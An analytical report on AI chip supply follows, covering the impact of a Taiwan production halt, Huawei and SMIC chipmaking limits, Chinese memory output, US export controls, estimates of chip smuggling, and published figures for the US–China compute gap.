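TSMC's Arizona factories could raise *f* by making AI chips instead of phone chips. But a wafer takes about half a year to become part of a server, so a switch in January would deliver only about 6 million H100e by the end of the year. That would bring the stock to 45% of its expected size, if TSMC found packaging lines and enough memory. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most high-bandwidth memory, and Micron, the third large producer, makes much of its DRAM in Taiwan. A war that also disrupted shipping from South Korea could therefore halt production of even those AI chips made without TSMC.

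A Bloomberg Economics model, reported in The Columbian's *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan*, assumes that a blockade would cut production of advanced electronics by 60%, and that a war, which would also disrupt South Korean supply, would cut it by 85%. If AI chip production fell by the same amounts, the stock of AI chips would reach 64% of its expected size after a blockade and 49% after a war. The 60% figure is probably too low for AI chips, which depend on Taiwan more than most electronics do.

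Chips already on their way to data centres would reduce the effect of a halt in the first few months. If installation took three months, only about 40 million of the 50 million H100e would be running when the halt began. The other 10 million would keep arriving until spring, except for any stuck in Taiwan. The running stock would end the year at half of its expected size, or at 63% if installation took six months.

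Deliveries would resume some time after the factories did. Wafers that were partway through production when the factories stopped might be unusable, and their replacements would take another half-year. If the factories were damaged, the gap in deliveries could last for years.

During the halt, an AI company could use only the chips it already controlled or could persuade others to give up. The five companies that own most of the world's AI chips would be in a strong position, while OpenAI and Anthropic would depend on their rental contracts. A new laboratory with excellent software might find no chips to rent.

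A halt in Taiwanese chip production would not necessarily end a software explosion. Ten months of software progress at the recent rate would offset a 2.5-fold shortage of chips for running models of a given ability, and AI researchers might make that progress sooner. But if progress depends on large experiments, a halt would slow the leading laboratories when they had the most to gain from more computing power.

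### American holdings against Chinese production

By one calculation, the American stock of AI chips at the end of 2025 equalled about 16 years of Huawei's 2026 output. Other figures support this estimate. Epoch AI places 72% of AI computing power in the United States, which is about 14.4 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. The world will probably add 30–40 million H100e in 2026. If Nvidia sells 60% of that and Huawei makes 4% as much as Nvidia, Huawei will make 0.7–1 million H100e, and the American stock equals 15 to 20 years of that output.

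If the US share stays at 72%, the gap will widen by the end of 2026. The US will then have 36–43 million H100e, equal to 45 to 50 years of Huawei's output at its 2026 rate. The number of years could be higher because Epoch AI's estimate is "less than" 4%.

This is a measure of size, not a forecast of how long China would need to catch up. If Huawei doubled its output every year, it would produce more than the entire 2026 American stock within five years. But in a twelve-month halt, even a doubling would give China less than 2 million additional H100e. The United States would keep most of its advantage through that year, though a five-year halt could erase it.

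### Why China's economy is more exposed but its AI industry may not be

In a study Epoch AI published on 6 October 2026, Daniel Carey estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. Carey traced chips through input-output tables and modelled a shock in Taiwan and a decoupling in which countries cut their trade ties.

An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other industry. *Vulnerabilities in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a 2023 OECD paper, uses such tables to measure how much different industries depend on chips. In the standard form, a matrix *A* lists the inputs that each industry needs for one dollar of output. If *d* is what final buyers want, the total output *x* that every industry must produce is:

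*x = Ax + d, so x = (I − A)<sup>−1</sup>d*

Here *I* is the identity matrix. The inverse adds up direct purchases, suppliers' purchases, their suppliers' purchases, and so on. Suppose a carmaker buys $600 of chips and $4,000 of electronic parts for each car, and chips make up 15% of the value of those parts. The parts then contain another $600 of chips, so each car depends on $1,200 of chips, twice what the carmaker buys directly.

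This kind of accounting explains why China would come out as more exposed. A missing chip idles the rest of the production line, and manufacturing is about a quarter of China's economy, compared with about a tenth of America's. China also assembles many of the world's phones and computers.

The method has some general weaknesses. It usually assumes that industries cannot change their mix of inputs or draw on inventories. It measures dependence in money, although a carmaker can lose a $30,000 sale because it lacks a $1 chip. Its industry categories are also broad, so an AI processor may fall in the same category as the controller of a washing machine. The 2.7 is therefore only a comparison of two economies under particular assumptions.

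Other models also show larger losses for China than for the United States, but the gap is smaller. In a war scenario published in Insurance Journal (2026), output falls in the first year by 11% in China and 6.6% in the United States, a ratio of 1.7. South Korea's loss is larger than either, at 23%. A 2022 industry study put the losses from a cutoff of Taiwanese chips at 16% for China and 11% for the United States, according to a New York Times report relayed by Finviz. These models estimate lost output rather than measuring exposure directly, and the war scenario includes damage unrelated to chips.

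These ratios do not apply to AI, because the two countries use different AI chips in different quantities, and a shortage of car chips can badly damage an economy while its data centres run as before. If China still receives about 10% of the world's new AI computing power, it will get 3–4 million H100e in 2026, and Huawei's 0.7–1 million would be about a quarter of that. China could in principle keep this quarter during a halt in Taiwan, as long as Huawei had the memory and other parts it needs. The United States would keep almost none of its new supply and, measured in H100e, would lose several times as much as China.

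In AI, the United States is more exposed than China to a halt in Taiwanese production of new chips, but the chips it already has protect it much better. Which matters more depends on how long the halt lasts. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* warns that the United States would become much more vulnerable if China ended its own dependence on Taiwanese factories first.

### Whether dependence prevents a war or invites one

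Many Taiwanese believe that the factories protect them as a "silicon shield". In their view, China would not attack because doing so would wreck its own economy, and other countries would have a strong reason to come to Taiwan's aid. The Institute for Economics and Peace estimates that a blockade would shrink China's economy by about 7% in the first year and Taiwan's by nearly 40%. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* suggests that Washington should use its own dependence to make the business case for stability at home and in Beijing.

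Stratechery's *Chips and China* argued in 2022 that US restrictions on chip sales had raised the risk to Taiwan. If China cannot buy the best Taiwanese chips anyway, the prospect of losing the factories does less to deter it from attacking, while the United States would still suffer from their loss. This argument is weaker because China's large electronics industry uses many Taiwanese chips that the restrictions do not cover.

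Chip factories in America could weaken the protection Taiwan gets from its chip industry. If the United States made its own chips, it would have less reason to fight for Taiwan, and China might recognize this. Geopolitical Monitor's *East Asia Semiconductors Will Decide the Next US-China Arms Race* makes this argument against both tariffs and the drive to move production out of Taiwan. The risk applies mainly to the 2030s, because so much of the production and packaging will stay in Taiwan until then.

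Domino Theory's *The Feedback Loop Driving the Taiwan Crisis* describes chip dependence as a cause of the tension over Taiwan. In August 2022, the speaker of the US House, Nancy Pelosi, visited Taipei and discussed chips with TSMC's chairman. China responded with military exercises that simulated a blockade, and within three months the United States had passed its chip subsidies and imposed export controls. But the order of these events does not show that chips caused them. China objects to visits by senior American politicians because it claims Taiwan, and it objected to them long before the island made AI chips.

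AI could give China a new motive to blockade Taiwan. If the Chinese government expected the United States to win a takeoff, it might see a blockade as a way to cut off its rival's supply of chips. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* accepts that AI progress could change China's calculations, but argues that China may well act for unrelated reasons before its leaders take AI that seriously.

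A blockade would be a poor way for China to win a fast takeoff. It would stop new chips from reaching both countries and leave the United States with about seven times as much AI computing power as China. China would have to act years before the takeoff, or expect a slow one, to change which country had the most chips. A desperate government might still prefer a smaller American lead to a growing one, and it might miscalculate. The latest unclassified assessment by US intelligence agencies, cited by The Straits Times, is that China's leaders do not plan to invade in 2027 and have no fixed timetable for unification.

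## Why China's manufacturing base does not yield enough AI chips

China accounts for nearly 30% of the world's manufacturing output, more than any other country, but it makes relatively few AI chips. Its companies badly want them, because US export controls keep them from buying Nvidia's best ones. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the telecoms company that designs China's leading AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei accounts for about 80% of China's production, so the whole country would make about 5% as much as Nvidia.

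### Fewer chips, and weaker ones

| 2026 estimates | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia ÷ Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.9 |
| Average computing power per chip | 0.59 H100e | 3.9 H100e | 6.6 |
| Total computing power | 880,000 H100e | 23 million H100e | 26 |

Huawei makes about a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia, and each is nearly seven times weaker. Together, these gaps make Nvidia's total output of computing power about 26 times Huawei's, which Epoch AI rounds to 25. Even at the ends of Epoch AI's confidence intervals most favorable to Huawei, its output is only 6% of Nvidia's.

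Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's four-year-old H100. It compares better on memory speed, which often matters more when a model generates text. The 950DT, the version with faster memory, can read 4 terabytes a second, half the rate of Nvidia's B300. If it costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, and a B300 costs $40,000, buyers get the same memory speed per dollar from both.

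Nvidia's CUDA software lets developers use more of a chip's theoretical speed than CANN, Huawei's newer equivalent. When the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia chips.

### What China loses without EUV

SMIC, China's leading chip foundry, cannot buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. It prints its finest layers with older deep ultraviolet machines, using several exposures where an EUV machine might need one. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage through 2030.

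More exposures also mean more chances to ruin a chip. If a process has 1,000 steps and each leaves a die intact 99.99% of the time, 90% of the dies survive. At 99.9% per step, only 37% do. Chipmakers can't reopen a finished die to fix one layer the way a car plant can repair a bad weld, so experience making cars or appliances helps less than one might expect. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, put SMIC's yields at 7 nanometres below 50%, compared with 90% for TSMC.

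Larger dies are more likely to have faults. Epoch AI assumes that 70% of the 137-square-millimetre dies for one of Huawei's phone chips have no faults. At the same fault density, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would have none. This probably explains why Huawei made the dies of the 950 smaller than those of its predecessor, the 910C. The table applies Epoch AI's fault density to both chips.

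| Chip | Size of each of its two dies | Dies without faults | Chips per wafer | Computing power per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 665 mm² | 18% | 7 | 5 H100e |
| Ascend 950 | 400 mm² | 35% | 25 | 13 H100e |

Huawei more than doubled what it could get from a wafer by giving up a third of each chip's computing power. Both chips would do better in practice because some faulty dies are still usable, but a TSMC wafer of Blackwell chips provides about 49 H100e.

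SMIC nevertheless has enough wafers to make many more Ascend chips. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) gives 60,000 wafers a month as a conservative estimate for SMIC's advanced processes in 2026. At 25 chips per wafer, all the 950s in Epoch AI's estimate would take about 3,500 wafers a month, or 6% of that total. If SMIC used every advanced wafer for the 950, it could make dies for about 9 million H100e a year, 40% of Nvidia's 2026 output. So the small number of Huawei chips is not explained by the lack of EUV, though their weakness is.

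SMIC's DUV machines are also mostly foreign. China began producing its own immersion DUV machines, the more advanced kind, only in 2026, according to *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026). *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese output at five DUV machines a year, compared with 130 for ASML, though Chinese toolmakers do much better in etching and depositing films. Huawei is funding lithography suppliers and pressing SMIC to use their machines. But China's flagship machine contains lenses from the German company Zeiss, which sells them only to ASML, according to *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026).

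### Memory limits the number of chips

Until 2026, Huawei relied heavily on foreign parts. TSMC made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies that Huawei obtained through intermediaries, in violation of export controls. Chinese companies also stockpiled about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the month between the US announcing controls in December 2024 and enforcing them, according to Patel and colleagues. Huawei's 910C needs eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips.

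Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Its estimate for that year combines four sources of memory. The last column is calculated from each chip's speed, and its total is within 2% of Epoch AI's figure of 880,000.

| Chip | Memory | Chips | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 H100e |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 H100e |
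| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 H100e |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 H100e |

More than 40% of Huawei's computing power in 2026 therefore depends on foreign memory, and only about 14% comes from chips with Chinese HBM.

The first row of the table shows how a company can partly get around a shortage. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei could not make even a million Ascend chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Huawei then released the 950PR, which appears to use cheaper memory similar to that in phones. The chip is meant to process a user's prompt before the model starts to answer, a job that needs less memory speed.

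Epoch AI calculates how many chips Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone after the stockpile runs out. It assumes that CXMT, China's largest maker of DRAM, raises its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. It also assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM at first and 65% by 2028, as other Chinese chip designers compete for it, plus all the HBM made by XMC, a smaller producer. On these assumptions, Huawei's output is around 1% of Nvidia's throughout the period, and in 2028 Huawei makes just under 1 million H100e while Nvidia makes nearly 100 million.

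That 1% leaves out chips like the 950PR, which use slower memory. If that memory is Chinese, as seems likely, domestic memory of all kinds is enough for about 500,000 H100e in 2026, or 2% of Nvidia's output. Huawei plans a 960PR for the third quarter of 2027, which, judging by its name, may also use slower memory.

The reason for the gap changes over time:

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei using only Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
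|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | About 200 times | About 100 times |

By 2028, China has far more memory, but Nvidia's chips do much more computing per gigabyte. More HBM would then help Huawei less, and the lack of EUV would become the larger handicap. Huawei could put more processor silicon beside each gigabyte, but that would require more of SMIC's wafers. The 2028 figures are uncertain because Nvidia has not settled how much memory its Rubin Ultra chip will carry.

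Recent news suggests that even the first part of this forecast may be optimistic. CXMT plans to begin limited production of HBM3E despite yields of only 20–30%, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. SK Hynix, which has sold HBM3E in volume since 2024, has yields of about 70%. In tests, CXMT's version performed more like the previous generation, HBM3.

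Stacking turns small differences in layer quality into large differences in yield. If each layer of an eight-layer stack is good 85% of the time, 27% of the stacks work. At 96%, 72% do. CXMT may therefore be closer to SK Hynix in skill than the overall yields suggest, but for now it needs nearly three times as many wafers for each usable stack.

Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) concludes that no Chinese manufacturer can yet produce HBM in volume. If so, Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may be too high. Huawei is shipping HBM of its own design but does not name the manufacturer, so outsiders cannot easily check either claim.

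### A more pessimistic forecast and a more favourable one

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations reached a similar conclusion in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025), which considered two cases for Huawei's production.

| Case | Chips in 2025 | Chips in 2026 | Chips in 2027 | Share of Nvidia's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million | Under 3% in 2025, 1% in 2027 |
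| Aggressive | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million | 5% in 2025, 4% in 2026, 2% in 2027 |

Huawei has done better than McGuire's median case. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, which matches his aggressive case, and Epoch's estimate for 2026 is halfway between his median and aggressive cases. But McGuire's main point still holds, because Huawei's share falls even in the aggressive case. He was arguing against the sale of Nvidia's H200 to China, and that argument is stronger if Huawei is weak.

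The analyst firm Futurum expects China to overcome the controls much sooner. Its report *Escape Velocity* (2026) predicts that by 2028 CXMT will make HBM4-class memory, SMIC will have good yields at 5 nanometres, and US controls will no longer limit what Chinese AI can do. It points out that Huawei's quarterly AI chip revenue rose from $340 million to $4.73 billion in just over two years, and that CXMT's revenue grew 20-fold in less than three years.

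Those high growth rates only weakly support the forecast. Huawei earned much of its revenue from chips with TSMC dies and Samsung memory, which it can no longer get in the same way. CXMT's revenue comes mostly from ordinary DRAM, whose price has soared. Futurum also relies on the opinions of Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who wants permission to sell in China. It expected CXMT to ship the equivalent of HBM3E in 2026, but the company has barely started production.

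Futurum also judges Chinese chips by a lower standard than Epoch AI and McGuire do. It accepts that they will not match Blackwell and argues that they need only be good enough. That could be true for running existing models, especially if better software reduces the computing power they need. In a takeoff, however, the number of AI researchers and experiments depends on total computing power, where the gap is largest.

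### Bigger clusters, cheap power and state money

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips, while Nvidia's standard rack joins 72. A new system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, joins 8,192. On paper, it has about 4,100 H100e of computing power, about the same as 23 of Nvidia's Blackwell racks.

Any chip in Nvidia's rack can exchange data with any other at full speed, even when all of them are busy, whereas messages between distant chips in Huawei's SuperPoD pass through shared links that can become congested. The SuperPoD should therefore work best when engineers can keep heavy traffic between neighbouring chips. It may suit models that consist of many "experts" and use only a few for each token, because the experts can sit on different chips and exchange small messages. Huawei has not published measurements of the whole system's performance.

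Huawei has deployed more than 1,000 systems built from the 910C, and the 950 version is in large-scale commercial use, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). Reporter.gr's *Το σχέδιο της Huawei να γίνει η «Nvidia της Κίνας»* reports that the systems went to more than 370 customers. If each system contains 384 chips, the average customer has computing power equivalent to about 800 Nvidia H100s, so this computing power is widely scattered.

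DeepSeek plans a larger cluster of at least 160,000 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, according to Inc. Russia. That is half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. It would give DeepSeek about 80,000 H100 equivalents, 7% of what Epoch AI projected for Colossus 2 in July. Clustering lets China build a larger single system, but it does not increase the country's total supply of chips.

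Cheap power helps China run less efficient chips. According to the specifications Blablová and Rahman collected, Nvidia's B200 does about twice as much computing per unit of electricity as the 910C. China could afford the extra electricity the 910C needs. Huang says China has data centres that are fully powered but empty, which suggests it has more power than chips to use it.

Money is not the main obstacle either. A state investment fund put $2 billion into CXMT, and SiCarrier, a toolmaker linked to Huawei, raised $2.8 billion, according to Patel and colleagues. CXMT has three DRAM fabs running and three more under construction or in planning, which could raise its capacity to more than 600,000 wafers a month. It made a profit of $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, enough to keep making HBM at a 25% yield until its engineers learn to improve it.

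This learning could greatly increase China's output of AI chips by 2030. In an optimistic scenario, Epoch AI supposes that China's memory makers process 2 million DRAM wafers a month by then and use 30% of them for HBM. Huawei could then make 12–18 million H100e a year, up to 20 times as much as in 2026. But that would still be less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

### Stacked logic and a Chinese EUV machine

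Huawei plans to make better chips without EUV by using LogicFolding, which splits a processor's circuits between two layers of silicon bonded one on top of the other. This fits more transistors into the same area and shortens some of the connections between them. Huawei introduced its first phone with such a chip, the Mate 90 Pro Max, on 1 October 2026, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). The company reports 54% more transistors per square millimetre and either 41% less power or a 13% higher top speed, depending on the chip's settings.

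AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips because they produce far more heat and have larger dies. LogicFolding relies mainly on bonding whole wafers together, so a good die can end up on a bad one. At Epoch AI's fault density, about half of stacked phone chips would work, compared with 12% of stacks of two 400-square-millimetre dies and less than 2% of stacks of two 800-square-millimetre dies.

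Epoch AI expects Huawei's first Ascend chip with stacked logic in 2030. Nvidia is likely to stack logic in its Feynman chips in 2028, using a much denser TSMC process. Huawei aims to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031, but its chips would probably use more power and cost more than chips made with that process.

A Chinese EUV machine would remove the underlying handicap. The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims* recounts a December 2025 Reuters report that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype. The prototype generates EUV light but has not produced a working chip. The government wants chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. Korean experts interviewed in Jo's (2026) *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* doubt that China will have a commercially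 viable machine within ten years.

Two start-ups are working on the light source. In October, Langdao Silex showed a prototype that it says produces 15 watts, while commercial machines need roughly 500. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* notes that the company probably measured the light where it is created, before mirrors absorb much of it. EUVIC Optics raised about $7 million in November to develop a source with a different kind of laser, according to iXBT's *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026). Its prototype is suitable for inspecting chips and testing light-sensitive coatings, but not for mass production.

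ASML's history gives a rough idea of how long the rest could take. Its early machines exposed wafers with up to 11 watts of EUV light in 2012, and chipmakers began volume production with EUV in 2019. China could move faster because it knows which approach works, but it also has to build the mirrors, the wafer stages and a supply chain that ASML developed with foreign partners.

### What would show that China is catching up

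Launch dates are weak evidence of how many chips Huawei can make while parts are scarce. In September, Huawei moved the 960DT, its next chip for training, forward by three quarters to early 2027. That should roughly halve Nvidia's lead in computing power per chip, which Epoch AI had expected to reach 17.5 times in 2027. But Huawei's 2025 roadmap gave the 960 twice the memory and twice the speed of the 950DT, so the same supply of HBM would be enough for half as many chips, with about the same total computing power. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei admitted supply cannot keep up with demand, and the company has raised the price of the 950DT by 60%.

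Chinese firms' share of the domestic market can also be a misleading measure of chip supply. Morgan Stanley expects them to hold 86% of China's AI chip market by 2030, up from less than half in 2025. They could reach that share simply because Nvidia's chips are unavailable, even if China remains short of computing power.

Total output is a better test. The computing power Nvidia produces each year should grow about fourfold between 2026 and 2028, so Huawei would have to make chips equivalent to almost 4 million Nvidia H100s in 2028 to keep its present share. That is about four times what Epoch AI thinks China's supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) will support. An early sign of such growth would be the Chinese memory maker CXMT raising its yields of HBM3E above 50% while processing tens of thousands of wafers a month. Teardowns could confirm it if they showed Chinese-made processors and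 HBM in Ascend chips that Huawei was selling by the million.

If a leading Chinese laboratory trained its best model entirely on Ascend chips, that would show that the chips' software and large clusters work. DeepSeek and others still use Nvidia chips for training and Chinese chips mainly for running finished models.

The first real milestone in lithography would be a working chip made with a Chinese EUV machine, followed by regular deliveries of the machines to SMIC. Nvidia's Rubin chips require about 3.5 EUV machines for each gigawatt produced per year. At that rate, China would need about 35 machines to add ten gigawatts of AI chips a year, half of what the United States is adding in 2026.

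## How large the US compute lead is under export controls

China's factories supply only part of the AI chips that Chinese companies use. Most of the others are Nvidia chips, which those companies buy legally, get from smugglers or rent in data centres abroad. The size of the American lead therefore depends on US export controls as well as on how many chips Huawei can supply. Published estimates of the lead range from 1.5:1 to 49:1, mainly because analysts compare different things. The ratio is about 7:1 for all AI chips sold since 2022, counted by the country they ended up in.

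### What the controls cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which exports need a licence. On 7 October 2022 it restricted advanced AI chips as a class, along with computers that contain them and certain machines for making them, according to its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). Its earlier controls on computing applied to chipmaking equipment or to particular companies, such as Huawei in 2019. With the 2022 restrictions, BIS wanted to stop China both from buying advanced chips and from producing its own.

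Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China that exchanged data with other chips more slowly than the originals but did arithmetic about as fast. BIS banned those too in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has plenty of fast memory but only about 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed. BIS began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025 but relented in July. The Chinese government then restricted H20 imports.

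In December 2024 the United States extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more types of chipmaking equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also extended its authority to more products made outside the United States, as Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains. This gave it the power to stop Samsung, a South Korean company, from selling HBM to China.

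### A year of H200 sales

In December 2025 President Donald Trump decided to let Nvidia sell the H200, which does arithmetic as fast as the H100 and has faster memory, to approved Chinese customers. BIS published the rule on 15 January 2026, and Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists its main conditions. Shipments to China could not exceed half of what American customers received, or use production capacity that those customers needed. Independent testers had to check the chips in the United States, where the government charged a 25% tariff on them. Sellers also had to identify the final users and prevent unauthorized remote access, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026).

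Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports" of chips so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government. It was granting import licences case by case, and the first H200s for ByteDance and Tencent arrived in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Each company reportedly had American permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China.

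Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, cites a price of $27,000 per H200 for Chinese buyers, which would make this about 90,000 chips. According to Financial Express, Reuters reported that around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for permission to enter the mainland. Those would cost $16 billion at the same price, so most of them cannot be part of that quarter's sales. Public reports don't explain the difference.

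On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. She gave no reason. By then, the policy had added perhaps 100,000 H100e to a Chinese stock of about 2 million. If the chips in Hong Kong ever cross the border, they would add another 600,000.

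### Legal imports and smuggled chips

Analysts estimate legal imports by dividing Nvidia's revenue from a chip by its price. This works best for chips that Nvidia sold only in China. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the April 2025 licence requirement, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s. Chinese buyers therefore paid around $80,000 per H100-equivalent, five times the price of the same processing power in Blackwell chips, though the H20s also came with a lot of memory.

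For chips that Nvidia sold worldwide, analysts also have to guess China's share. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies bought about 198,000 A100s, the H100's predecessor, before October 2022, when they could still buy them. Those chips equal only 62,000 H100e.

Epoch AI estimates chip smuggling to China from both ends of the trade. At the supply end, court documents and press reports from 2024 and 2025 describe nearly 300,000 H100e that went missing or that intermediaries diverted towards China. Two cases account for almost 90% of these. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips (about 141,000 H100e) to a front company that passed many of them on to China. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported about 50,000 more chips (111,000 H100e) than Nvidia could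 find at Megaspeed's sites.

Some of those chips may never have reached China, and many smugglers have probably escaped notice. The estimate has to correct for both:

*smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected*

If three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the missing Megaspeed chips and all the others reached China, subtracting another fifth for inaccurate reports leaves about 150,000 H100e. If investigators detect 25% of smuggling, which is Epoch AI's median assumption, the total is about 610,000. At 10% it is 1.5 million, and at 80% it is 190,000. Epoch AI's full simulation varies all these assumptions at once and gives a median of 530,000, with a 90% range from 180,000 to 1.6 million. The detection rate affects the estimate most, and Epoch AI based it partly on evidence about tax evasion and corporate fraud.

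In China, journalists have found dozens of dealers who openly sell banned chips, which is legal there. The simulation for 2024 assumes between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then adds chips that users obtain without a dealer, probably a little under a fifth of the total. This method gives a median estimate of 700,000 H100e over 2024 and 2025.

Combining the two methods, Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100e into China through 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's computing power. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up most of it. Some chips appear in the evidence for both methods, so their agreement supports the estimate less than it would if the evidence were separate. ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100e is not independent either, because both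 it and Epoch AI's count of dealers built on an earlier estimate by CNAS.

Customs data provide a separate check. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. At about $18,000 per H100e, the price in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy around 180,000 H100e. If the whole difference consists of AI servers, this one route could account for more than a quarter of the median estimate.

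### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them. Until November 2026, US rules generally let them rent computing power in other countries, unless the user or purpose was itself restricted. Estimates of Chinese compute usually leave these chips out because they are outside China and not Chinese-owned.

Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how many chips Chinese customers rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the number between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. It starts with the 16 million H100e that American cloud companies own and allows for what American laboratories rent. The upper figure is a limit, not a plausible estimate, because it would mean Chinese customers used more than half of those chips. Even the lower figure roughly equals all the chips that smugglers brought into China through 2025, and it would cut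 the American lead in usable compute from about 7 to 1 to a little over 5 to 1.

BIS moved to close this route on 16 November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will give a Chinese company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score on this measure is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is about 750 H100s, less than a two-thousandth of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

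The rule counts linked data centres as one, so a customer cannot stay under the limit by splitting an order between them. It also covers companies that rent chips to train models for Chinese clients, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Exports to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States and reports monthly. BIS also repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a set of worldwide limits that was issued by the Biden administration in January 2025 and never enforced.

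Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. The rule was due to take effect on 19 November, so that period runs into February 2027. The rental market may change little before then. China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures but named none, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

A forecast by the investment bank Jefferies suggests that the rental market is large. Jefferies expects the rule to cost Nvidia $44–62 billion in data centre revenue next year, The Vanguard USA reports. At Blackwell prices, that would pay for 3 to 4 million H100e, about three times what all of China's chipmakers will produce in 2026. Some of the loss would come from buyers in places like Malaysia who serve no Chinese customers but have to wait for licences. Kress expects no loss, because other customers are waiting for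 the same chips.

### Why published leads differ

| Estimate | US lead | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, single projects | 1.5–2 to 1 | Largest American project and a pooled Chinese one, 2026–2027 |
| AI Futures Project, countries | 5 to 1 | Stock of advanced chips in 2024 |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | 5 to 1 | Known AI supercomputers, early 2025 |
| Epoch AI, by location | 7.2 to 1 | Chips since 2022, from customs and production data |
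| Institute for Progress, October 2025, with smuggling | 11–12 to 1 | New chips in 2026, if China smuggles 4% of American output |
| Epoch AI, by owner | About 14 to 1 | Five largest American owners and all Chinese companies, end of 2025 |
| Institute for Progress, October 2025 | 31 to 1 | New chips in 2026, with no exports or smuggling |
| Institute for Progress, December 2025 | 21–49 to 1 | The same, by 8-bit or 4-bit speed |

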